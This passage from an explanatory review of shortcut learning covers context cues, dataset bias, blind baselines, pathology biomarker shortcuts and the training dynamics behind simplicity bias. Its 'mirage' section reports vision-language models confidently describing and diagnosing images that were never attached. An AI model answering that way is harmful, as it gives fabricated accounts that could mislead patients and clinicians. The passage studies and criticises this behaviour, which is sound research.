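The actual method uses probabilities instead of hard labels in the first step, but the correction has the same form. The last step multiplies the odds, as above, by adding their logarithms. If the classes are not equally common, the method subtracts the starting log odds once, because both cues' probabilities already include them.

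Surprisingly, a classifier trained on the pseudo-labels can be more accurate than the pseudo-labels themselves. Within each class, errors in the shape cue are unrelated to the background, so they weaken the link between background and animal by a known amount. If shape predicted the animal barely better than chance, the method would still work in principle but would need far more pictures.

The proof assumes that the stable cue has the same relation to the label in every setting, that the two cues are independent given the label within each setting, and that the stable cue is informative in the new setting. The method also needs the stable predictor's probabilities to match how often it is right. Even the first assumption is hard to meet. If the new region has a hundred camels for every cow, a cow-like shape is much less likely to be a cow there, even though cows look the same.

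In one artificial dataset, the stable cue was right 75% of the time, while the unstable cue was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training settings and 10% in the test setting. Ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy in the test setting. A method that tries to use only stable cues reached 74.9%, and Stable Feature Boosting reached 89.2%, close to the maximum possible 90%. Stable Feature Boosting did almost as well on a second artificial dataset that violated the independence assumption, but *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* leaves open why it did.

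The gains on real data were much smaller. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same object classes, re-weighting added 2 to 3 points for each style. On a set of medical images, all the methods did about equally well once the researchers had tuned them properly. The large gains came from data built with a strong, reversed cue, and it isn't clear how often such cues occur elsewhere.

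The proposal can use the grass only after the classifier has learned to recognise cows without it, which is what critics of shortcuts ask for. It also needs a collection of pictures from the new setting, so it would not help with a single photograph of a cow on a beach.

### Why people usually recover

Critics can accept the human experiments and still object that people usually recover from a misleading context. Someone might miss a sofa on an African plain in an 80-millisecond glimpse, but almost anyone would see it given a clear photograph and a few seconds. By contrast, the commercial classifier in Beery and colleagues' example failed to report a cow in an ordinary picture of a beach.

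Recovery is consistent with the odds rule. In the third row of the cow table, better evidence from the shape outweighs the sand, and people can get better evidence by looking again. They also seem to notice when they should look again. In a second experiment by Biederman and colleagues, students knew in advance which object to judge and where it would appear. After 150 milliseconds, they detected 88% of the violations and wrongly reported one in about 10% of normal cases. A person who notices something out of place has a reason to look longer, while a standard classifier processes the picture once and gives its labels.

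Critics are right that the need for context when an object is only glimpsed doesn't justify errors on clear pictures. An error on a picture that looks clear to us is defensible only if the network itself has weak evidence about the object, which is possible. In Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds make up a little under a quarter of the training pictures, and a land background is 19 times as likely with a landbird as with a waterbird. The odds that a bird pictured on land is a landbird are therefore about 62 to 1. An ideal recogniser that expected these frequencies would misclassify a waterbird on land unless the bird's appearance favoured "waterbird" by more than 62 to 1. So the 60% accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues found on the worst group does not by itself show that their network gave the background too much weight.

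Xiao and colleagues found a reliance on backgrounds that is harder to defend. Their network trained on original photographs scored only 2.5 points higher than one trained on random backgrounds where the background helped, and about 18 points lower where it did not. The 2.5 points are probably an underestimate, because only the network trained on random backgrounds had seen pasted objects in training. Even so, the network trained on original photographs seems to have learned less about the objects than it could have. The odds rule can't justify that, because it takes the evidence from the object as given.

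Anyone defending this view must therefore show not only that context is informative, but also that the network learns as much about the object as it would have without the cue and gives the background no more weight than the frequencies justify. In the cow example, swapping grass for sand should change the odds by a factor of 81, and a much larger change would mean that the network gives the background too much weight. The background should change the answer mostly when the object is hard to make out. The network should not report a cow in an empty pasture, because the absence of any animal is strong evidence against one. Finally, the training frequencies must hold where people use the network, or the network must have some way to learn the new ones.

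## The view that the data and the tests are at fault

The people who collect the training pictures, not the network, determine whether the frequencies in those pictures match the ones found in use. Some researchers therefore blame the data and the tests. In their view, a network that answers "cow" when it detects grass has done what its training rewarded. They think the mistake was to collect pictures in which cows usually appear with grass, and then to test the network on similar pictures.

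Standard training adjusts a network f to reduce its average error on n labelled examples:

L(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the penalty for answering f(x) when the label is y. L depends only on the answers and the labels, not on how a rule reaches its answers. If a rule based on the object and a rule based on the context give the same answers on all n pictures, L is the same for both. If a few cows stand on sand, a perfect object rule has a lower L than the context rule, but only by the penalty on those few pictures.

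In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) showed how distinctive image collections are. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve well-known collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Classifiers they trained to recognise cars or people in one collection usually did worse on the others.

They traced the differences to how people build collections. People choose certain kinds of picture, and photographers frame objects in habitual ways. Each collection also has its own sample of pictures that do not show the object. If a collection has boats on water but no water without boats, a network can find every boat by finding water. If pictures of empty water were added, that rule would produce errors, which would discourage the network from learning it in training and reveal it in testing.

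### Blind baselines

One influential blind baseline comes from *natural language inference*, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The correct answer depends on the premise, but the classifier still got about 67% right on one standard dataset and 53% on another. Guessing would get about a third right on either.

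The cause was how people had written the examples. Crowd workers read a premise and made up one hypothesis of each kind. To contradict the premise, many added a negation, as in the earlier "never" example. To write an implied sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Gururangan and colleagues also showed that leading models did much worse on the questions that their premise-blind classifier got wrong, so the models' overall scores had overstated their ability.

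Datasets of questions about pictures had the same problem. On the first large one, from 2015, a network that read only the question got about half the answers right, and adding the picture raised this to just under 60%. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "yes" to 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". People had mostly asked about things that were in the picture. For many questions, Goyal and colleagues collected a second, similar picture with a different answer, so that a network could no longer get the answer from the question alone.

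### Answers about missing images

Recent vision-language models can do far more than those networks, but blind baselines still cast doubt on the tests. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories from chest X-rays to car number plates, and sent them to leading models without any pictures. They call an answer a *mirage* if it describes the missing picture without expressing doubt. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*, they tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude.

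The models gave mirages more than 60% of the time, on average across the categories. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models gave mirages 90 to 100% of the time. Answers from the companies' own apps mentioned the missing image more often than answers from the same models through the programming interface, but adding a line that said there was one attachment removed most of that difference. The scoring also favored a high mirage rate. GPT-5, one of the models under test, judged the answers, and any answer that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt counted as a mirage, even if it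 described very little.

Medical mirages were biased towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, and falsely told it that an image was attached. Many answers were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease, including heart attack and melanoma. If a patient's photograph of a mole fails to upload, the model could therefore still diagnose cancer.

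Asadi and colleagues suspect that training encourages this, because a model asked about an image is rewarded for the right words whether or not it got them from the image. They did not test this explanation by changing the training. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) changes the training objective for ten base models and reports that the remaining mirages are concentrated where a valid image is hard to tell from a wrong one.

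Mirages may also have more than one cause. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that some come from biases in the text and others from a false image that the model constructs internally. Better-written questions would remove the first kind but might do little about the second.

### High scores without the pictures

In the same study, Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result its *mirage score*. Each model's average score was 70 to 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

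The table compares three of the models on three benchmarks, using their counts of correct answers. MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM has medical cases with pictures, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects. Each cell gives accuracy without images, then with them.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 43.8%, 61.5% | 44.9%, 63.5% | 32.1%, 68.8% |
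| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9%, 65.5% | 49.2%, 65.9% | 37.9%, 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9%, 76.0% | 49.6%, 68.0% | 44.6%, 81.0% |

Random guessing would get about 20% on the first two and 25% on the third, so every model did clearly better than chance without the images. The MMMU-Pro result is especially concerning because the benchmark had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer. Such a filter may not work against newer models, particularly if the questions are public and end up in training data. Adding the benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which is consistent with the questions having been in its training data.

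But these numbers support a weaker conclusion than the one Asadi and colleagues draw. They state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. In the table, however, Gemini-3-Pro gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA, more than the 32.1% it scored without them, and its gain also exceeded its score without images on MedXpertQA-MM. The mirage score also does not correct for guessing. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model with 70% accuracy with images that guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. Random guessing would score 20% on MedXpertQA-MM, and subtracting that from both of GPT-5.1's scores lowers their ratio from 67% to 52%.

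These prompts also required the models to select an answer. A correct guess under that instruction is not evidence that the model would ignore a picture if it had one. Similarly, the background-only scores on ImageNet-9 are not evidence that a model would ignore the object if it were present. Asadi and colleagues accept that models do use images. Most of their evidence is about the tests, and that evidence is strong.

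Their most striking blind baseline is a small text-only model with about 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions, after removing every X-ray. On a held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists is not a fair test of medical skill, because they had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. But the result does mean that a high score on ReXVQA alone is poor evidence that the test-taker examined the X-rays.

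A blind baseline can also miss cues. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. They infer that the model works differently when it proceeds as if it had an image, and that testers who ask for guesses underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone. The extra instruction may have had other effects, such as making the model more cautious, so the inference is tentative. Either way, testers should remove the image and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

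### Cleaning a benchmark

If some questions give away their answers, we can try to delete them. Asadi and colleagues' procedure, *B-Clean*, works as follows:

1. Run every model under comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them got right.
3. Compare the models on the remaining questions, with images.

Only 23 to 26% of the questions on the three benchmarks remained, and the models' ranking changed on two of them. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell by about 8 or 9 points for two models and stayed level for the third. On MicroVQA, it fell from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1, with similar drops for the others.

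The deletions overstate how many questions were faulty. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of them (1 − 0.8³), even if the text contained no clues. The surviving questions are also an unrepresentative sample, because they include those where the text suggests a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them, which is worse than random guessing, even though it had the images. That is hard to explain if the questions measure only vision, but it makes sense if the procedure kept questions with misleading text and the model still gave the text some weight. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

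Adding second pictures, as Goyal and colleagues did, avoids this problem because it changes the right answer without selecting the questions that models get wrong. But it takes more work, because somebody has to find the pictures.

### X-rays from several hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), who trained the pneumonia network described earlier that could identify the hospital, also tested how the data affected the results. They resampled X-rays from two hospital systems so that pneumonia was either equally common in both or ten times as common in one. With equal rates, a network trained on the mixture did about as well at a third hospital as on its own test set. With unequal rates, its score on its own test set went up, but the improvement did not carry over to the third hospital. The type of network was the same each time, so the difference came from how they mixed the data.

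DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined an extreme case in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. They studied networks trained on X-rays of infected patients from one source and other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. The networks relied partly on text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders, and they did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

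In both cases, a careful collector could have avoided the difference between sources. It is less clear what a collector should do when the cue is part of the disease.

### Tumours with more than one mark

Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tumour under a microscope, but they usually need a separate molecular test to identify the tumour's mutations. Many groups have trained networks to predict mutations and other *biomarkers* from images of the slices. Biomarkers are measurable features that help doctors choose a treatment. Dawood and colleagues (2026) asked whether such networks detect the biomarker itself or other features that tend to accompany it, in a Warwick-led study published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The study used data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?*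 (2026).

Their main example is a mutation in the gene BRAF, which in colorectal cancer often occurs with *microsatellite instability* (MSI), a sign that the tumour has trouble repairing its DNA. A network can predict the mutation fairly well by detecting MSI. Invented numbers for 1,000 tumours show how this could mislead a tester.

| Tumours | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| With MSI | 150 | 50 |
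| Without MSI | 50 | 750 |

A network that detects only MSI, but does so perfectly, predicts BRAF status correctly in 900 of the 1,000 tumours. Medical researchers often use another measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the network ranks a random mutated tumour above a random unmutated one, counting ties as half. The AUC here is 0.84. But within each group, with or without MSI, the network gives every tumour the same score, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

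Testing within such groups is called *stratification*, and Dawood and colleagues used it on real networks. The University of Warwick's March 2026 statement, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, reports that accuracy fell substantially within groups such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with MSI. According to the study, as quoted in The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*, confusing MSI with a BRAF mutation "would misguide treatment selection".

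The study also had a version of the blind baseline, which used the grade pathologists already give each tumour to describe how abnormal its cells and structure look. The university reports that, for certain tasks, the networks were just over 80% accurate, while the grade alone gave around 75%. So the networks added perhaps five percentage points to the accuracy available from the grade. The gap may be wider on other tasks, and The Pathologist says only that models using grade sometimes came close.

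Stratified scores can also be misread. If a mutation makes a tumour grow in a way that pathologists grade as high, the high grade reflects a real effect of the mutation. Comparing only tumours of the same grade removes that effect, so even a network that had learned the right biology would lose accuracy. A drop in accuracy within strata therefore shows that the overall score depended on features shared with other conditions, but those features may still be relevant.

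The study also doesn't show that the slides lack molecular information. A review of 110 studies, *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, concludes that they do contain it and that networks can extract it. But overall accuracy can't show whether a network is using information about BRAF or about whatever accompanies BRAF, so even many good overall scores leave Dawood and colleagues' question unanswered.

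### Is a reliable cue spurious?

Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author of the Warwick study, compares predicting BRAF from MSI to predicting rain from umbrellas. The comparison is good, but umbrellas do predict rain, and someone glancing out of a window would be right to use them, so it is not obvious that such a cue should be called spurious.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that some of these correlations are very dependable. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness does not affect the tides, but it would still help to predict them.

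Machine-learning researchers rarely use "spurious" in its statistical meaning. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and sorted their reasons for calling a correlation spurious, allowing more than one reason per paper.

| Why the correlation is spurious | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 126 (44%) |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| It is harmful | 80 (28%) |
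| A person would not use it | 53 (18%) |
| It is not causal | 12 (4%) |

These reasons can conflict. Abusive posts online often mention minority groups, so a filter that treats the word "gay" as a sign of abuse follows a stable pattern, but it censors harmless posts. Generalisation is no more objective as a standard, because no rule works on every possible set of data and somebody has to choose which sets count. For example, a network might work on pictures from another city but fail on pictures from another continent.

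*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), gives the best argument for separating "a person would not use it" from "it does not generalise". With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. A useful feature is *non-robust* if tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the picture can make it point the other way. They then tested whether such features carry real information:

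1. They took a photograph of, say, a dog and chose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. They changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network answered "cat".
3. They labelled the picture "cat", though to a person it still showed a dog.
4. They trained a new network on a whole set of such pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs.

Although almost all the labels in its training data look wrong to people, the new network correctly classified about 63% of a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would get 10%. The faint patterns from step 2 must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. A network that uses them is relying on a real regularity that people can't see, and nothing in its training favors the ones people can see.

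Whether a network should use a cue that predicts reliably in one hospital depends partly on what the prediction is for. The metal token that identified the hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays was informative only because they had pooled scans from places with different rates of pneumonia. Where every scan carries the same token, it doesn't help to identify which patients are ill. Other cues vary within a hospital. If staff used a portable scanner for patients who were too ill to walk, and the scanner left a recognisable mark, the mark would be evidence of illness for as long as the staff kept to that practice. A network that only had to forecast how many beds the hospital needs could reasonably use it.

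A doctor who wants a second opinion on one patient has a different problem, because the doctor already knows that the patient could not walk. If the network's answer rests on the same fact and the doctor treats the answer as independent evidence from the lungs, the doctor counts that fact twice. Similarly, the pathologist already has the tumour grade, so the network's five-point improvement over the grade matters more than its 80% accuracy. A reliable cue can therefore be useless, or even harmful, to the person reading the score.

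### What the data leave undecided

The strongest evidence for blaming the data is that changing only the data can change what a network learns, as it did when Zech and colleagues resampled theirs. The remedies are also fairly easy to apply. Collectors can balance their sources, and testers can report blind baselines, results within groups and the score achievable from what the user already knows. A method called G-AUDIT searches a dataset for likely shortcuts before training.

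These remedies work best for cues that somebody has recorded. Balancing pneumonia rates across hospitals requires knowing which hospital each scan came from, and nobody can list every faint pattern like those Ilyas and colleagues found. Every finite dataset will contain some accidental correlations, so better data can reduce the problem but won't eliminate it.

The claim that a network only does what it was rewarded for is also incomplete. Bell and Wang note that infinitely many rules fit any fixed training set, and that developers have limited control over which one training finds. If shape and background predict the label equally well, a network earns the same reward for using either. If reward were the whole explanation, networks should have no consistent preference between them. But networks do show a consistent preference in experiments where both cues are equally predictive in the data,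 so the preference must come from the network and the way it learns.

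## Why training favours the cue that is easier to learn

An experimenter can test for such a preference by making several cues equally predictive and seeing which one a network uses. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) did this with pictures of simple shapes on a black background. In the training pictures, colour, size, shape and orientation always changed together, so any one of them was enough to predict every label. In the test pictures, they varied independently. For example, if small red triangles had label 1 in training and large blue squares had label 2, the label a network gives a small blue triangle indicates whether it learned to use colour.

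A plain feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, each trained from ten random starting points, all relied overwhelmingly on colour. Their accuracy was close to 100% when the correct answer depended on colour, but when it depended on another cue, the feedforward network and the transformer got about a third right, the same as guessing among three labels. The ResNet also learned a little about size, shape and orientation. When colour was removed as a cue, the networks relied most on size.

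On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though this order was less clear. None of the three accounted for all of the networks' answers, so they probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by how complex each cue is. They trained ResNets of different sizes to find the smallest that could learn each cue almost perfectly on the training pictures. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The ResNet relied on the cues in the same order. According to the theory of *simplicity bias*, far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. This bias may also be why large networks generalise as well as they do.

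Scimeca and colleagues found some support for this when they took networks that already used shape, size or orientation, disturbed their parameters and retrained them. With larger disturbances, the networks shifted towards using colour. But solutions based on shape withstood larger disturbances than those based on size, which doesn't match the order of complexity. They also measured complexity by the size of a ResNet, so their order reflects what is simple for a ResNet.

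### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They generated data in which they could set a cue's predictivity and availability independently. Each example started as two numbers, one for each cue, and a cue's predictivity was the chance that the sign of its number matched the label. They then mixed both numbers into an input of 100 values. They made a cue more available by multiplying its number by a larger factor, or less available by passing it through extra nonlinear transformations. When two cues are correlated, even the best possible classifier may give some weight to the less predictive one, so they counted only the reliance beyond that as bias.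 This makes the comparison fair to those who defend the use of context, because it allows for all the weight that the frequencies justify.

When each cue was right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. Amplifying a less predictive cue enough made the networks rely on it more than on the more predictive one. This bias grew with network depth and was much smaller in linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

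They got similar results with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the larger shape's colour was the more available cue. A ResNet-18 relied too much on that colour even when it was the worse predictor. This could help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

Hermann and colleagues also derived how the two properties trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger a × μ, where a is the cue's availability (the factor that multiplies it) and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in units of the spread within the class. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the network is more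 sensitive to the second cue if it is more than 1.24 times as available.

The derivation uses several approximations, and the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards. The derivation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

### A regression worked by hand

Logistic regression is simple enough to show how availability affects training. Suppose there are 100 training pictures, each with a label y of +1 for a cow or −1 for a camel. The target feature always equals y. The context feature is +3 for grass and −3 for sand, and its sign agrees with y in 95 of the pictures. The model's output is

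f = w_o × (target feature) + w_c × (context feature)

and it answers "cow" if f is positive. The loss on each picture is log(1 + e^(−yf)), known as the logistic or *cross-entropy* loss. It depends only on yf, the picture's *margin*, which is positive if the answer is right and larger if the model is more confident.

Both weights start at zero. The loss then has a slope of −1/2 with respect to every margin, so one gradient step of size η sets each weight to η/2 times the average of y × feature:

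- w_o = (η/2) × 1
- w_c = (η/2) × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = (η/2) × 2.7

Each feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its size. The target contributes (η/2) × 1 and the context contributes (η/2) × 2.7 × 3, which is 8.1 times as much. In the five exceptions, the contributions have opposite signs and the context's is larger, so the model misclassifies all five.

The size of the context feature scales both the gradient and the feature's contribution to the output, so a size of 3 multiplies its effect after one step by 9. Even a context feature of that size that agreed with the label in only 56% of pictures would then outweigh a target feature that always agreed, because 9 × (0.56 − 0.44) = 1.08, compared with 1 for the target.

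The table continues the training with η = 0.1.

| Steps | Contribution of target | Contribution of context | Margin of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.41 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.8 | −1.5 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The model classifies the 95 ordinary pictures correctly after the first step, but takes about 230 steps to get the exceptions right. From then on, it relies mainly on the target.

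We can also work out where this training ends. If a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the *maximum-margin solution*. This consists of the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every picture a margin of at least 1. Here the conditions are:

- Ordinary pictures: w_o + 3w_c ≥ 1
- Exceptions: w_o − 3w_c ≥ 1

Adding them gives w_o ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w_o = 1 and w_c = 0, so context ends up with no weight relative to the target. The example therefore explains why a model relies on context early in training, but not why the reliance would last. This may be why Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks. With enough training, a linear model can make up for a feature's size by adjusting its weight.

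### When the gradients run out

The model keeps relying on context partly because a picture contributes little to training once the model classifies it confidently. In the regression, a picture with margin m pulls on the weights in proportion to 1 / (1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. After 60 steps, the ordinary pictures have a margin of about 3.1, mostly because of the context, and the total pull on the target's weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.08. Half of the remaining pull comes from the five exceptions. Without the context feature, the target's weight would have reached about 1.7 by then instead of 0.8.

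*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for cases where common features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined it more generally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled, so that some examples contain both. The proof assumes two classes, cross-entropy loss and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters.

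They also showed the effect in a small ReLU network trained to separate two curved bands of points. When a straight line could not quite separate the bands, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When they moved the bands slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only one coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

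Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can be useful because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is equally reliable in the test data.

In the regression, the exceptions eventually undo the starvation, because the model has to use the target to classify them correctly. If all 100 backgrounds matched the labels, the maximum-margin solution would be w_o = 0.1 and w_c = 0.3, and context would permanently contribute nine times as much as the target. Context can also remain dominant when the data contain exceptions, if the model can fit them without using the target.

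### Memorising the exceptions

Suppose each of the five exceptions also has details of its own, such as an exact pattern of pebbles, which act as an extra feature of size 10 that is zero in every other picture. A hundred unrelated details of size 1 would have the same effect. The model can now use context for the ordinary pictures and memorise the rest:

1. A context weight of 1/3 gives the ordinary pictures a margin of 1, and adds 0.11 to the sum of squares.
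2. The exceptions now have a margin of −1, so each needs another 2 from its own details. This takes a weight of 0.2 for each exception, and the five together add 0.20.

The total is 0.31, compared with 1 for using the target alone. In the best solution, context contributes 0.76 and the target 0.24. This solution classifies all 100 training pictures correctly. On a new exception, whose details it has not memorised, the margin is 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52, so the answer is wrong.

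Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, proved a more general result. Their target feature also predicts the label perfectly, and each example includes many random noise values that a model can use to memorise it. If there are few enough exceptions to the shortcut, enough noise values and a large enough shortcut feature, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the target. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than there are training examples.

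They also trained such a model on 1,000 examples with 300 input values each, in which the shortcut was right 90% of the time. The model classified all the training examples correctly, but it was less than 40% accurate on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. Using the target feature alone would have given 100% accuracy on that test data.

This case is hard to reconcile with the view that relying on context is a sensible use of evidence. The context adds no information once the model has the target feature, so the best possible rule would ignore the context. Puli and colleagues attribute the model's reliance on it to the loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, and the easiest way to enlarge the smallest margin is to combine the shortcut with memorised noise. In the same setting, a rule that gives every training example an equal margin has to use the target feature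 alone, so they propose losses that encourage equal margins.

Memorisation also matters when the target is noisy, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained models of different sizes, weighting the examples so that rare groups counted as much as common ones. One task was to tell blond hair from other colours in photographs of celebrities, where most of the blond people were women. The smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The largest networks made no training errors but had a worst-group test error above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the models large enough to fit every training picture had at least 42.4%. Average error still improved with size on both datasets.

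One explanation is that large models tend towards the solution that requires the least memorising. In one simulation, the spurious cue was almost noiseless but wrong for 300 of the 3,000 training examples. The target features were so noisy that the best rule using them alone would misclassify about 16% of the examples, or 476, so relying on the cue left fewer to memorise. With balanced groups, where the cue was wrong half the time, larger models did better than smaller ones on the worst group too.

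Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every model size when training put no extra weight on rare groups. Small models did better only when training added that weight and they had too little capacity to memorise the rare groups. These results therefore do not show that larger networks always rely more on spurious cues.

### A proof for a nonlinear network

Most of these proofs concern linear models or networks that behave almost linearly. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer ReLU network throughout a period of ordinary training. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone gives any information about the label, so no linear rule using only these two can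 compute the label. The third value is the spurious cue, which equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining values are noise.

The theorem assumes that:

- λ becomes small as d grows, faster than 1 / log d;
- the network starts with small random weights and is wide enough;
- it trains by gradient descent on the logistic loss, in small steps, with a large batch of new examples at each step.

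As d grows, the network's accuracy after about log(d) / η steps approaches 100% on examples where the cue matches the label and 0% on the exceptions. For one range of starting weights, it has by then trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the cue were absent.

The proof tracks how each part of the weights grows. The part that responds to the cue grows exponentially from early on, while the part that responds to XOR starts far behind. Once the cue gives most examples a large margin, their gradients shrink and the XOR part almost stops growing. This is much like gradient starvation, but in a nonlinear network. Memorised exceptions can't be the cause, because the network never receives the same batch twice.

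The theorem applies to a limited period of training and to data with almost no exceptions. In simulations with a larger fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that some neurons eventually learned XOR, while the others kept responding to the cue.

They also analyse a simplified version with a single neuron, in which XOR always overtakes the cue eventually. While the XOR part is small, it grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ) / λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. The rate is 0.28 if 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.014, or about 20 times slower, if 0.1% are. With rare exceptions, training could easily stop before XOR has caught up.

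### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

The *neural tangent kernel* is a function of two inputs that measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. If training on one picture of a cow on grass also raises the "cow" score of most other pictures with grass, the kernel is large for those pairs of pictures. In a very wide network, the kernel barely changes during training.

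The *eigenfunctions* of the neural tangent kernel are patterns of output across the data, such as "high on grass, low on sand", and training corrects the error in each one separately. Each has an *eigenvalue*, which sets how fast the network learns it. With squared-error loss, the error that remains in a pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the slower pattern still has 63% of its error when the faster one is down to 1%.

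Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this to linear networks. They assume that the data form clusters and that most examples are in clusters that share the shortcut feature. If the cluster centres are about equally far from zero, the patterns that match the large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

They also calculate how much weight each pattern has when training with squared error is complete. If the centres are at right angles to each other and all at distance 1 from zero, the size of the weight for a cluster with share π of the data is π / (S + π), where S is the average variance within clusters. Compare a shortcut cluster with 45% of the data and a cluster of exceptions with 5%:

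| Variance within clusters (S) | Weight for shortcut cluster | Weight for exceptions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
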